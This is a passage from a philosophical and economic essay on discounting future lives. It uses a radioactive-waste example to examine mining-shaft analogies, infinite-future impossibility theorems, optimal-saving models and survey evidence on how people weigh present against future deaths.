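| Relationships weaken over time | The more the sizes of two people's regions differ, the less they can do with or for each other |
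| Later people's existence depends on our choices | A larger region of concern contains more people who owe their existence to the agent |
| We share more burdens with people close to us in time | Their regions of concern overlap more with ours |

The regions don't explain the reasons very well, because the reasons depend on how rich each generation is relative to the other, not on the size of its region of dependency. If the economy collapses and people in 2326 are much poorer than we are, their region is still larger than ours. The principle then gives the same answer as before, although the argument from equality now favours them. Beard and Kaczmarek concede in a footnote that an approaching catastrophe could have this effect and might even justify a negative rate.

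The best support for Beard and Kaczmarek's view is an example about a mining accident. Two shafts, A and B, each contain injured miners and others who can help. A narrow tunnel lets people crawl from A to B but not back. You are in A and can help one person in either shaft. People from both shafts can help the injured in B, but only people in A can help the injured in A. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should care more about the injured in A. They agree that everybody should count for one, but they take this to mean that everybody should receive equal care, not that each of us must give equal care to everyone.

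Taken literally, equal care requires far more than Beard and Kaczmarek want. Suppose shafts A and B each have ten injured miners and ten helpers, and each helper has one hour to give. If one helper crawls from A to B, the injured in A get nine hours and those in B get eleven. Equality therefore requires every helper to stay in their own shaft. By the same reasoning, if every generation were the same size and had the same needs, each would have to spend nothing on those that follow. Yet Beard and Kaczmarek think we have important obligations to ensure that humanity has a future.

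Care also matters mainly for what it achieves. Suppose the helpers in B will save six people without you and eight with you, while in A you could save one. If you crawl through to B, eight people live instead of seven. If you stayed in A, it would be hard to explain to the relatives of the two people you could have helped save in B that those two had already received enough attention.

Another pair of shafts differs in the number of possible helpers. In shaft C, two miners could each save the one injured person. In shaft D, 200 miners could each save one of 100 injured people. A miner who refuses in C leaves the rescue to one other person, while a miner who refuses in D leaves it to 199, of whom 99 could also refuse without anyone dying. Beard and Kaczmarek think the duty to help is stronger in C, so it would take a greater danger or burden to excuse a refusal there. They suggest that being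 almost the only person who can help may itself create a special relationship with the victim.

Most people would probably agree about C, but a neutralist can explain why without discounting anyone. A refusal in C is much more likely to result in a death, and the estimate of how many people will die should account for that difference in probability.

### Helpers who will not help

We can separate the number of helpers from that probability by supposing we know that the other people who could help won't. Beard and Kaczmarek, crediting the philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Theron Pummer, ask whether we would still have a stronger reason to help people in the present if a crystal ball showed that future people would neglect the less fortunate among them. They call this an important challenge and leave it for later work.

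The waste store is a case of this kind. About ten generations could seal it before it leaks in 2326, but the engineers are certain that none of them will. Those generations may deserve most of the blame, but the 10,000 people will still die. If the government could excuse itself because others could help but won't, it could also refuse to buy the hospital equipment because thousands of rich people could pay for it and haven't. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse from a government, and it is no better when the potential helpers live later.

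Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that we may wrong distant people by failing to prevent a harm to them, even if a later generation prevents it. In his example, people today could limit a severe change in climate that would otherwise harm people two thousand years from now, but they spend the money on trivial benefits for themselves. A generation living a century later solves the problem, so the harm never occurs. Floris thinks the original choice still wronged the distant people, because it took no proper account of their claims. As the benefits were trivial, the example doesn't show that we would wrong anyone by leaving a problem to our successors in order to save lives today. Floris himself believes that we owe more to present people when equally serious interests conflict. He bases this on moral status rather than the direction of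 causation. He thinks distant people have a lower moral status for now because they are only "expected persons", who will probably exist.

If a catastrophe kills everyone in 2050, there will be no later generations to help. Only people who live before then can prevent the deaths, so the victims are like the injured miners in shaft A. The lives that would have followed depend on the same people, since nobody will be around in 2100 to have children or start again. The argument that later generations can look after themselves therefore fails for both the deaths and the missing lives. This fits Beard and Kaczmarek's conclusion that a time preference does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction.

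Their argument works better for dangers that later people could also prevent. If astronomers discovered an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2500, and people in 2400 could deflect it just as easily as we could, we could reasonably leave most of the work to them. The important date is the last one on which somebody can help. The waste store's victims would have no later helpers if the government could seal it only this year, but they would have plenty if anyone could seal it until 2325. A yearly δ gives the 10,000 deaths the same weight in both cases.

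Beard and Kaczmarek consider a similar objection, in which we must choose between preventing a small catastrophe soon and a larger one later, and nobody else can prevent either. They dismiss this case as too unlikely to matter, because later generations will usually have some chance of preventing the larger one. That may be true of most dangers, but not of a later disaster that becomes unavoidable early on.

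Lloyd's view gives a different result, because overlap doesn't depend on whether anyone else can help. Deaths in 2050 would lose little of their weight, but most of the missing lives would have weights close to the floor. He uses published cost estimates to compare two donations of $3,500. One goes to the Against Malaria Foundation and saves about one life soon. The other reduces the risk of extinction from biotechnology. At the most favourable estimate, $0.10 per year of life, it adds about 500 lives in expectation, nearly all far in the future. If the floor is somewhat below 1/500, the donor should choose the malaria donation. At the least favourable estimate, $100 per year of life, the malaria donation is better even without a discount.

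Lloyd finds a floor below 1/500 reasonably plausible, because saving one person from dying tomorrow may be more urgent than saving 500 people from dying in a million years. But agreeing with him about the missiles in Bunker requires a weight only slightly below five-sixths after seventy years, so someone could agree and still put the floor at a half. Lloyd also grants, for the sake of argument, that a duty to bring people into existence is as strong as a duty to save them and fades in the same way. His own theory gives no reason to expect this, because overlap is a relationship between two agents, and someone who is never born has no region of concern, whether her life would have begun next year or in a million years.

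### Lower concern or a fair share

Lloyd is trying to show that time itself weakens our duties. Most of Beard and Kaczmarek's argument is instead about how much the present generation has to do for everyone who comes after it. In their last mining case, a woman climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues. She can help them more easily than people on the surface can, but it would be unfair to leave all the work to her. She can fairly expect the others to come down and help, even if this is less efficient overall.

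They respond in the same way to Parfit's objection that some later people will be worse off than we are. They argue that helping people who are poor today would have been a heavy burden for rich Victorians, whereas a billionaire such as Jeff Bezos can help them and remain extremely well off. Richer people in the future will likewise be better placed than we are to help the poor of their own time. This is a sensible point about who should pay, but it gives no reason to think that a poor person's death in 2326 matters less, and it doesn't help her if her rich contemporaries don't pay.

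A limit on sacrifice also works differently from a discount. Suppose an official can save either 100 people in 2226 or 110 people in 2426, at the same small cost to today's taxpayers. Because the cost is the same, fairness to the present gives her no reason to save the smaller group. Even a δ of 0.1% would lead her to save the smaller group, because the 110 would count as about 90 from the point of view of 2226. If Beard and Kaczmarek have established only a limit, she should save the 110.

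They do suggest a way to derive a discount rate from fairness. People today should make a sacrifice for the future when the later benefits exceed it by more than the long-term interest rate. Otherwise, in their view, the arrangement exploits the present generation for coming early in history. This complaint resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's worry about excessive saving. If the official applies this test directly to lives, sealing the store fails whenever the interest rate is above about 1.5%, the rate at which the two projects count equally. At 3%, the leak would have to threaten about 710,000 people before she could ask people today to give up 100 lives.

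But the interest rate is a poor measure of what is fair. As Broome pointed out, it mostly reflects how cheaply an economy can supply future goods, and a later death is no less bad for the person who dies. The test also depends on the rate of return, not on the size of the sacrifice. A low return could excuse taxpayers from sealing the store even if it cost each of them only the price of a cup of coffee, and a high enough return would oblige them to pay even if it cost half their income.

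## Infinite futures and the argument from excessive sacrifice

Kenneth Arrow had two arguments for a positive δ that don't depend on family ties or the direction of causes. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) reports that he credited both to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. His "strong" argument is that treating all generations equally leads to a contradiction if there is no last generation. His "weak" argument is that equal treatment would oblige people to save far too much of their income.

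### Two endless futures

Suppose a waste store leaks in every second generation, for ever. Write 1 for a generation that escapes and 0 for one that suffers a leak, and compare two futures:

A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

B = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

B is the same as A except that somebody prevents the first leak. One generation is better off and none is worse off, so B seems clearly better. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn A into B by rearranging which generation gets which level. If dates don't matter, a rearrangement shouldn't matter either, so A and B are equally good. The problem can't arise with a finite number of generations, because rearranging them never changes how many 1s there are.

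Economists usually respond by weakening the equality requirement to finite anonymity, which requires indifference only to rearrangements that move finitely many generations. No such rearrangement turns A into B, so a planner can accept both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. Economists call the principle strong Pareto when a gain to a single generation, with no loss to any other, is enough to make an outcome better. The impossibility theorems derive a contradiction by adding a further condition.

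### The theorems

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied how someone might rank consumption programmes that never end. He assumed that a numerical function represents the ranking, that small changes to a programme change its value only slightly (continuity), and that changes in consumption can affect that value (sensitivity). He also assumed that there is a best and a worst programme, and that the ranking of what happens in one period doesn't depend on other periods. Finally, he assumed that if two programmes have the same first period, we can delete it and move everything else one period earlier without changing which programme is better (stationarity). Together these assumptions imply impatience for broad classes of programmes, meaning that it is better to have the more satisfying of two periods first.

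In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) proved that continuity and strong Pareto together rule out finite anonymity. For this continuity condition, two futures are close when no generation's level differs much between them. Two more futures, C and D, show why these conditions conflict. Generation 1 has a level of 0 in C and 1 in D. Each later generation has the same level in both futures, and these levels include 1 and every fraction between 0 and 1. D is better by strong Pareto.

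We can rearrange C using ten later generations with levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Generation 1 gets the level of 1, and each of the ten drops by 0.1, which leaves the lowest at 0. By finite anonymity the result is exactly as good as C, but it differs from D only in that those ten generations are 0.1 lower. With a thousand generations, each would be only 0.001 lower. Some futures exactly as good as C are therefore as close to D as we like, so continuity makes C as good as D, which contradicts strong Pareto.

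A neutralist can reasonably reject this kind of continuity, because it assumes that a loss becomes negligible when enough people share it. The thousand small losses add up to one unit, the same as generation 1's gain, so the rearranged future is close to D for each generation but not in total.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no rule can give every endless future a real-number score and satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation has only two possible levels. Their proof constructs a pair of futures for every number between 0 and 1. One future in each pair is better, so there must be a gap between their scores. The construction ensures that no two gaps overlap, so each gap contains a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the gaps can't all fit on the number line.

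A planner can still score futures if she accepts a weaker Pareto principle. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that Basu and Mitra later found a scoring rule that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto, which applies only when every generation gains. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, extend this to cases where nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain. When the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their rule prefers the future with fewer generations at the lowest level, then at the next lowest, and so on. But it ranks A and B equal because both have infinitely many generations at the lowest level, so preventing the first leak is no improvement under their rule.

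A planner can rank futures without giving them numerical scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist, but his proof doesn't describe one. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that nobody can construct one explicitly. Lauwers proved that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set, which mathematicians can't construct without the axiom of choice. Dubey and Laguzzi find the same obstacle for their weaker principle if well-being can take any value in a continuous range. A planner may therefore know that a complete and impartial ranking exists but be unable to use it to compare futures.

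### What the theorems leave open

None of these results supports a particular rate. Greaves reports Partha Dasgupta's observation that an arbitrarily small δ satisfies the theorems, and adds that the theorems give no grounds for objecting to a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year. Even at a rate of one part in a million a year, the 10,000 deaths in 2326 would count as much as 9,997 deaths today.

Diamond's conditions don't require discounting to begin soon. A planner could give equal weight to everyone who lives in the next million years and shrink the weights only after that. Her weighted sum would satisfy continuity and strong Pareto, and it would count the deaths in 2326 in full. Koopmans's stationarity would exclude this pattern, because deleting the early periods would make the discounting start sooner. But then the requirement to discount people in the next few centuries comes from stationarity,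 not from any difficulty with infinity.

The theorems also give no reason to think that a death in 2326 is less bad than a death now. They concern rankings of infinite futures, and a planner can treat any finite number of people equally without contradiction. Someone who gives up finite anonymity because of Basu and Mitra's proof must treat some generations unequally, but the proof doesn't establish which ones, or how she could justify this to the victims.

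Koopmans and Diamond may not have wanted their work used in this way. Koopmans wrote that he had set out to define impatience for an individual consumer. Chichilnisky and colleagues cite a personal communication in which Diamond argued that the results should not decide whether to discount future generations' welfare. According to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Koopmans's later writings show that he was "quite uncomfortable" with his result.

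### Ranking endless futures without a discount

The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, avoids infinite totals by adding up the well-being in each future from now until some date, and then moving the date forward. One future is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high from some date onwards. B overtakes A because it is one unit ahead from the second generation on. If nothing else differs, sealing the waste store overtakes buying the hospital equipment in 2326, when it has saved 9,900 more lives, and it stays ahead for ever. The criterion therefore gives the government a clear answer with δ at zero, even if humanity never dies out.

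The criterion can't compare every pair of futures. Suppose one health programme saves 100 people in the first year and 200 in every later odd-numbered year, while another saves 200 in every even-numbered year. The first programme is 100 ahead after each odd year and 100 behind after each even year, so neither overtakes the other. As the HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* points out, a plan that no other plan beats need not beat all the others. A planner can't replace the criterion with a score either, because Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no numerical function preserves its ranking.

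The criterion also keeps a slight preference for earlier benefits. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because the first has a higher running total after every odd-numbered generation and an equal one after every even-numbered generation. A neutralist who finds this arbitrary could call the two futures incomparable, but that would make the ranking even less complete.

Sometimes there is no best plan. In an example credited to the mathematician David Gale, infinitely many generations have to live off one cake. Making an uneven division more even always improves it, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations leaves each with nothing, which is the worst division. Discounting would give an answer by letting earlier generations eat most of the cake. Greaves reports that the economist Christian Gollier responds differently, arguing that we can often tell whether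 a policy improves on the status quo without knowing which policy would be best. For example, a government choosing between a hospital and a waste store doesn't need to identify the best possible plan.

A risk of extinction can remove the problem. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that expected total well-being is a coherent objective if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's well-being has an upper and a lower limit. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another 1,000 years, so a steady population of eight billion would have eight trillion expected years of life. If the population grows, the expected total is still finite as long as the hazard rate exceeds the growth rate. At 0.2% growth and a 0.1% hazard, the total is infinite, and it can also become infinite if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough. But when both conditions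 hold, a planner can give everyone who lives the same weight, so the strong argument doesn't justify a positive δ.

### How much would a neutral planner save?

Arrow's weak argument starts from an investment opportunity that only the first generation has. Suppose each dollar it gives up yields three cents a year for ever, and that later people are no richer than the first generation. The later benefits from each dollar are worth $3 if δ is 1%, $30 if δ is 0.1%, and an infinite amount if δ is zero. So at zero, however much the first generation has already given up, it should give up more. Beard and Kaczmarek compare someone who saves like this to a miser who grows very rich while living in abject poverty.

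In reality, later generations can invest too, and a standard model shows how much each of them should save. Suppose that every dollar of capital returns r a year, however much capital there already is. In the best plan, this return equals the social discount rate, so r = δ + ηg and consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. If society saves a share s of its income, capital grows at sr. Capital and consumption have to grow at the same rate, because otherwise society would either run out of capital or keep building up capital that nobody ever uses. Setting sr equal to (r − δ)/η gives

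s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With δ at zero, the share is simply 1/η, whether capital returns 1% or 10%.

Ramsey got this answer without adding up an infinite total. He assumed that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from it. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the well-being from one more unit of consumption, should equal the current shortfall. Suppose well-being is −1/c, where c is consumption, which gives an η of 2 and puts Bliss at zero. The shortfall is then 1/c and one more unit of consumption adds 1/c², so saving has to equal c, which means people save half their income.

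When η is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and a neutral planner has no best plan. Saving 99% forever eventually overtakes saving 98%, and saving 99.9% eventually overtakes saving 99%. Koopmans called this kind of result the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

These shares depend heavily on the assumption of constant returns. Suppose instead that 1% more capital raises output by only θ% (theta), where θ is less than 1, and that technical progress makes the economy grow at g in the long run. To keep up, society has to invest gK a year, where K is its capital. If output is Y, the return on capital is r = θY/K, so the share of income that society invests is gK/Y = θg/r. Since r still equals δ + ηg in the best plan,

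s = θg/(δ + ηg)

The table compares the first model, with a return of 5%, to the second, with θ = 1/3 and growth of 2%.

| η | δ | Saving with constant returns | Long-run saving with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 22% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% | 13% |

Doubling η halves a neutral planner's saving, a larger reduction than a δ of 1% produces. Diminishing returns have an even larger effect, cutting the neutral share to θ/η in the long run, although a society that starts with little capital would save more for a while. If capital includes education and knowledge, θ may be closer to two-thirds, which would double the figures in the last column.

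The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) uses the constant-returns model to criticise very low rates of pure time preference. With a return of 5%, Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1 imply saving 98% of income, a share it calls outlandish. The economist William Cline's δ of zero and η of 1.5 imply 67%, close to the more than two-thirds that Greaves reports from Arrow. Income in this model includes the return on every kind of capital, and saving includes spending on schools, research and protecting ecosystems, so these shares can't be compared directly with the saving rates in national accounts.

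Some economists conclude from such figures that η must be higher than Arrow assumed. That inference is fair only if a higher η also fits our other judgements, such as what share of a transfer from rich to poor we would accept losing. Choosing η to get a comfortable saving rate would be no better than choosing δ for that reason.

### A limit on sacrifice

Parfit thought that people who find these demands excessive really believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, not that benefits matter less the later they come. He argued that they should say this instead of hiding it in a discount rate.

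The difference can decide whether the government seals the waste store. Suppose people think nobody should have to save more than 20% of their income. With constant returns of 5% and an η of 2, a planner needs a δ of 3% to bring saving down to that level. At 3%, the 10,000 deaths in 2326 count for fewer than two deaths now, so she buys the hospital equipment. But a planner who applied the 20% limit directly, instead of raising δ, would seal the store, because the two projects cost the same and neither would bring saving anywhere near the limit.

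A strict limit also has an odd consequence, since people who had already saved 20% could refuse to give another dollar even if it would save a million lives. A more flexible rule could give the present generation's losses more weight, perhaps ten times as much as anyone else's, and unlike δ, this weight wouldn't compound over time. The 100 hospital patients would then count as 1,000, and sealing the store would still be better.

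Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, objects to the argument in three ways. He doubts that material investments keep paying off for centuries, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. A simple calculation supports this doubt. A single Roman coin invested at 1% for 2,000 years would have grown to about 440 million coins, and nobody has inherited such a sum. Rendall accepts that we can benefit distant people by leaving them a cultural legacy and an unspoiled planet, so his doubt doesn't apply to protecting them from radioactive waste.

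He also argues that the paradox of the postponed splurge solves itself. If it were right for us to invest nearly everything, it would be right for every later generation in a similar position, and people would always be poor. No plausible theory could require that. This is a good reply when the formula gives a savings rate of 100%, but a weaker one at 50%. With constant returns of 5% and an η of 2, people who save half their income increase their consumption by 2.5% a year and are about twelve times as rich after a century. Every generation could follow that plan without staying poor, so anyone who still finds it too demanding needs a limit like Parfit's.

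Finally, Rendall accepts that in theory it could be best for us to impoverish ourselves to give small benefits to rich people in the future. But he thinks telling people to do this would have terrible results, so a sensible consequentialist would instead aim to give every generation a decent standard of living. A neutralist can adopt that aim as a practical rule and still count every death equally.

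### Postponing treatment and eradicating disease

Two paradoxes in health economics resemble Arrow's arguments. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the years of healthy life that people lose to illness and early death, originally discounted later years at 3%, but its recent versions don't discount them. In *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) consider whether dropping the discount leads to absurd results.

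The infinite postponement paradox, a version of Broome's puzzle about postponing rescues for ever, arises when a planner discounts a programme's costs faster than its health benefits. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that she has to express both in the same units before subtracting one from the other. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and produces health benefits worth $1.2 million today. If she discounts costs at 3% and years of life at 1%, the money value of the benefits grows by about 2% a year, because richer people value health more. The programme's net value in today's terms rises from $200,000 to a peak of about $506,000 if she waits 46 years, then falls if she waits longer.

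She would therefore wait 46 years rather than for ever, which is still a long time for today's patients. If she doesn't discount years of life, the net value never peaks, and the paradox returns. Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that the people who go without treatment become worse off compared with later generations. A planner who gives priority to the worse off will eventually treat them first, so she can't keep the two discount rates fixed while she postpones one programme after another.

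The eradication paradox is closer to the problem of infinite futures. If eradicating a disease prevents deaths every year forever, its undiscounted benefit is infinite, so the whole health budget should go to eradication and none to people who are ill now. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that taking a dollar away from eradication usually only delays it. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and an extra $1 million brings eradication forward by a day, the money saves about 274 people. If spending it on treatment would save 300, treatment is better.

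This reply doesn't work if the extra money raises the chance of success instead of bringing the date forward. Preventing extinction is often like this, because a failed attempt is final. The benefit is then finite only because, as they also point out, the planet won't last for ever. But it can still be enormous. If 100 billion people will live later provided humanity survives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100,000 lives in expectation. A planner who wants to keep something for today's patients may therefore still need a limit on sacrifice.

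Fleurbaey and Zuber favour a low positive discount rate for health. In one version of their model, the rate equals the growth of longevity, which was about 0.7% a year over the past century. They discount because they give priority to the worse off, who mostly live in the present. They reject pure time preference, so their planner would give the same weight to people in 2026 and 2326 whose lives were equally long and good.

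### When prevention is cheap

Arrow's weak argument is about people who keep investing until they have little left to live on. It doesn't apply to a government that could prevent 10,000 deaths for the price of some hospital equipment. Arrow seems to have accepted this about climate change. In 2007 he wrote that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough to be "insensitive to the arguments about" pure time preference.

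Part of the argument's appeal also disappears when the loss is a death. Greaves observes that heavy saving seems especially excessive because it asks people to sacrifice for others who will be richer than they are. But as Broome pointed out, being richer doesn't reduce what people gain from being rescued. Refusing to buy a rich woman a second car is much easier than refusing to stop a leak that will kill her.

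If preventing the leak took half of everyone's income, people might reasonably refuse. But many of them would also refuse to give up half their income to save 10,000 strangers this year, and nobody takes that as evidence that the strangers' lives count for less.

Many cheap projects can together cost a lot. If a government had fifty ways to prevent later disasters and each cost 1% of national income, doing them all would take half of that income. A limit on sacrifice would then allow the government to leave some of them undone, though not simply because the disasters would happen later.

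## How people, experts and governments weigh future deaths

Economists have asked people how they weigh present deaths against future ones. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed households by telephone in Maryland, around Washington and across the United States in 1990 and 1991. In a typical version, interviewers said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and that the government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A would save the 100 now, and programme B would save the 200 later. If someone chose A, the interviewer usually changed the number of lives that B would save and asked again.

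The table shows how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life now, and the constant yearly discount rate this implies.

| Delay | Survey | Later lives equal to one now | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | National | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | 44 | 3.8% |

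These rates are far higher than any the philosophers defend. They fall steeply as the delay grows, so no single δ fits them. A life loses more than half its weight in the first five years, and over the next 95 the rate averages only about 3% a year. People seem to give a lot of extra weight to rescues that happen now and to discount more slowly after that, though the comparison is rough because different people answered questions about different delays.

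Nobody asked about a delay as long as the waste store's, so the result depends on how we extend the figures. At a constant 3.8% a year, the 10,000 deaths in 2326 count for about a ninth of one death today. Cropper and colleagues also fitted a curve on which the yearly rate is inversely proportional to the delay. On that curve, one life now equals about 94 lives in 300 years. The 10,000 deaths then count for about 106 deaths today, which makes sealing the store slightly better than saving the 100 patients.

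### What the respondents were thinking about

Respondents differed widely around the median. Forty-seven per cent preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in a hundred years, while about 10 per cent had negative discount rates, choosing the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

The median is sensitive to small changes in the responses because so many people wouldn't trade. Half the respondents wanted more than about 44 later lives for each present one, and 47% wanted more than 70, so only about 3% fell in between. If a few more people had refused the 7,000 later lives, the median would have been above 70.

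Some of these people may not have been weighing numbers at all. Cropper and colleagues asked a separate question, with no delay involved, about curing diseases that kill people of different ages. Around 40% preferred saving 200 forty-year-olds to saving 6,000 sixty-year-olds, although the older group had about sixteen times as many years left to live in total. They may have thought each younger person was worth thirty older ones, or many of them may have decided which group had the better claim and stuck with it whatever the numbers were. If so, they have no yearly discount rate for an economist to infer from their answers.

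The reasons people gave are stronger evidence against reading these figures as pure time preference. In the Washington survey, 31% of those who always chose the earlier programme said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Both are reasons to doubt that programme B is needed or will work, although the question had told respondents to assume that it was needed and would work. Another 32% said that one should live day by day. That comes closest to a preference for the present as such, although it sounds more like advice about one's own life than a judgement about strangers.

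Self-interest may also influence people's discount rates. In the surveys with delays of 25 and 100 years, the estimated rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points with every ten years of age, and was about 1.5 points higher for people with children under 18 at home. Presumably, older people do not expect to live long enough to benefit from the later programme, and parents want to protect their children while they are still young. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (2007) reports a similar pattern from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, in which concern about climate change declined steadily with age.

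The evidence for this is mixed. When Cropper and colleagues asked people directly, 40% said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these people were not significantly more likely to choose the earlier programme. Income and education made no difference either.

Cropper and colleagues found it "comforting" that the public discounts lives at nearly the same rate as money, for which the median rate over five years was 20%. A sceptic might find the match less comforting, because the money in question was a lottery prize, which the winner could invest, unlike a life saved. A general habit of answering "now" in telephone surveys would explain the match just as easily.

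### Different questions, different answers

The δ people apply to other people's lives changes with the wording of the question, so it isn't settled. Cropper and Portney describe a study in which Ola Svenson and Gunnar Karlsson asked 108 students in Stockholm to rate how serious a leak of spent nuclear fuel would be in various distant years, given that a leak in 2100 scored 10. About 30% of the students didn't discount. Among the rest, the average score for a leak in the year 10,000 was 5, which Cropper and Portney translate into a rate of under 0.009% a year.

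That rate is more than 400 times lower than the Maryland figure for a century. At the students' rate, the 10,000 deaths in 2326 would count for more than 9,700 present ones. But a score of 5 out of 10 need not mean that a leak matters half as much, and it doesn't show how many people the students would let die today to prevent it. The students rated how bad a leak would be, while the Americans surveyed by telephone said what the government should do. As argued in earlier sections, how bad something is need not determine what the government should do about it.

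The psychologist Shane Frederick tested the effect of wording in 2003 by putting several versions of the question to 401 people. The results varied widely, and many of the versions revealed no preference for the present generation. Frederick thought that a question's format affects which considerations, such as uncertainty, come to mind.

*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version of Frederick's survey question. Respondents chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in their own generation and none later, and one that would save 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal split.

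Anyone who adds up lives and discounts the later ones, at any positive rate, should choose to save all 300 now. So the result is hard to reconcile with δ as economists use it, but it doesn't show that 80% of people have a δ of zero. A neutralist who only adds up lives would be indifferent, since the total is 300 both ways. The people who chose the equal split probably wanted each generation to get its share. This concern for fairness might lead them to reject a programme that saved 400 people if all of them lived in the same generation.

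Graham and colleagues then asked nearly 10,000 British adults, in a random-sample survey run by the Office for National Statistics, to choose among three policies with different benefits for "your generation", "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation". Some questions were about saving lives and others about preventing disastrous floods. In both cases, most people chose a policy that benefited later generations at least as much as their own.

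This sample is much better than one of a few hundred students, and the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that the public cares mainly about itself. It is weaker evidence of how people value strangers in 2326, because the British question covers no generation after grandchildren. People who hear "your grandchildren's generation" are also likely to picture their own grandchildren, while "100 years from now" brings nobody to mind. The difference from the American surveys could therefore reflect kinship or social distance as much as time.

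Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting one's own later well-being from discounting the well-being of other people who will live later. Questions like these tend to mix the two. Most adults will be alive in 25 years, so a question with that delay is partly about themselves. With a delay of a century, the question is almost entirely about other people, but there is also more time for something to go wrong with programme B.

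None of these questions concerns lives that never begin. Caviola et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that lay people consider it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than morally neutral. This counts against the idea that ordinary morality is strictly person-affecting, but it doesn't provide a discount rate.

### Past pain, future pain and other people

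Greene argued that near bias mainly concerns people's own experiences. Researchers have tested a similar claim about future bias, the preference for bad experiences to be in the past and good ones in the future.

Parfit's best-known example is a hospital patient who can't remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. If Parfit were the patient, he would hope he had already had the ten hours. He thought this preference would vanish if the patient were someone he loved, and other philosophers agreed. Several of them argued that a preference that applies only to ourselves looks arbitrary and is probably irrational.

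In *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) tested this on people recruited online. They described an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage who wakes up unsure what the ship's food dispenser has been programmed to do. Either it has already served him ten helpings of a meal he hates, the last of them yesterday, or it will serve him one tomorrow. Other participants read about a favourite meal instead. The astronaut was "you" for half of the participants and a man called Freddie for the rest. The table shows how many preferred the option that was worse overall but had better timing.

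| Preferred | For oneself | For Freddie |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hated meals in the past to one tomorrow | 62.5% | 77.1% |
| One favourite meal tomorrow to ten in the past | 12.9% | 16.2% |

Responses depended almost entirely on whether the meal was good or bad. Whose meal it was made no significant difference, and the bias about hated meals was, if anything, more common when the meal was Freddie's. So people show future bias on behalf of others as well as themselves, at least about minor unpleasantness.

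An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In 2008, Eugene Caruso and colleagues asked people what would be fair pay for a session of dull data entry. Participants wanted 60% more for doing the work themselves in the future than for having done it in the past, but the date made no difference when a stranger did the work. Greene and colleagues suggest that people treat another person's case like their own when they know enough to imagine being in it. Caruso's participants knew nothing about the stranger, whereas the description of Freddie included his spaceship and five years of bland food.

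If that is correct, the bias extends to people we can imagine being, rather than applying to everyone equally. An anonymous victim in 2326 is more like Caruso's stranger than like Freddie. The data are also limited. Greene and colleagues excluded 220 of their 522 participants for skipping questions or failing an attention check, which left 70 to 88 in each group.

The experiment can't show whether time bias is limited to pleasure and pain, because everyone in it read about a meal. Even with pain, people may be thinking about more than the pain itself. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) review earlier work by some of the same researchers on painful events. When the story included permanent amnesia, most adults preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future. When they expected their memories to return, they had no clear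 preference. So what seems to be concern about past pain is partly concern about having to remember it.

In their first experiment, Shardlow and colleagues asked 325 adults to choose between two treatments for an invented brain disease. One involved an hour of intense pain that the patient would remember, and the other involved ten hours that she would permanently forget. Both treatments were in the future for some participants and in the past for others. The share who preferred the ten forgotten hours was 12% when the treatment was in the future and 34% when it was in the past.

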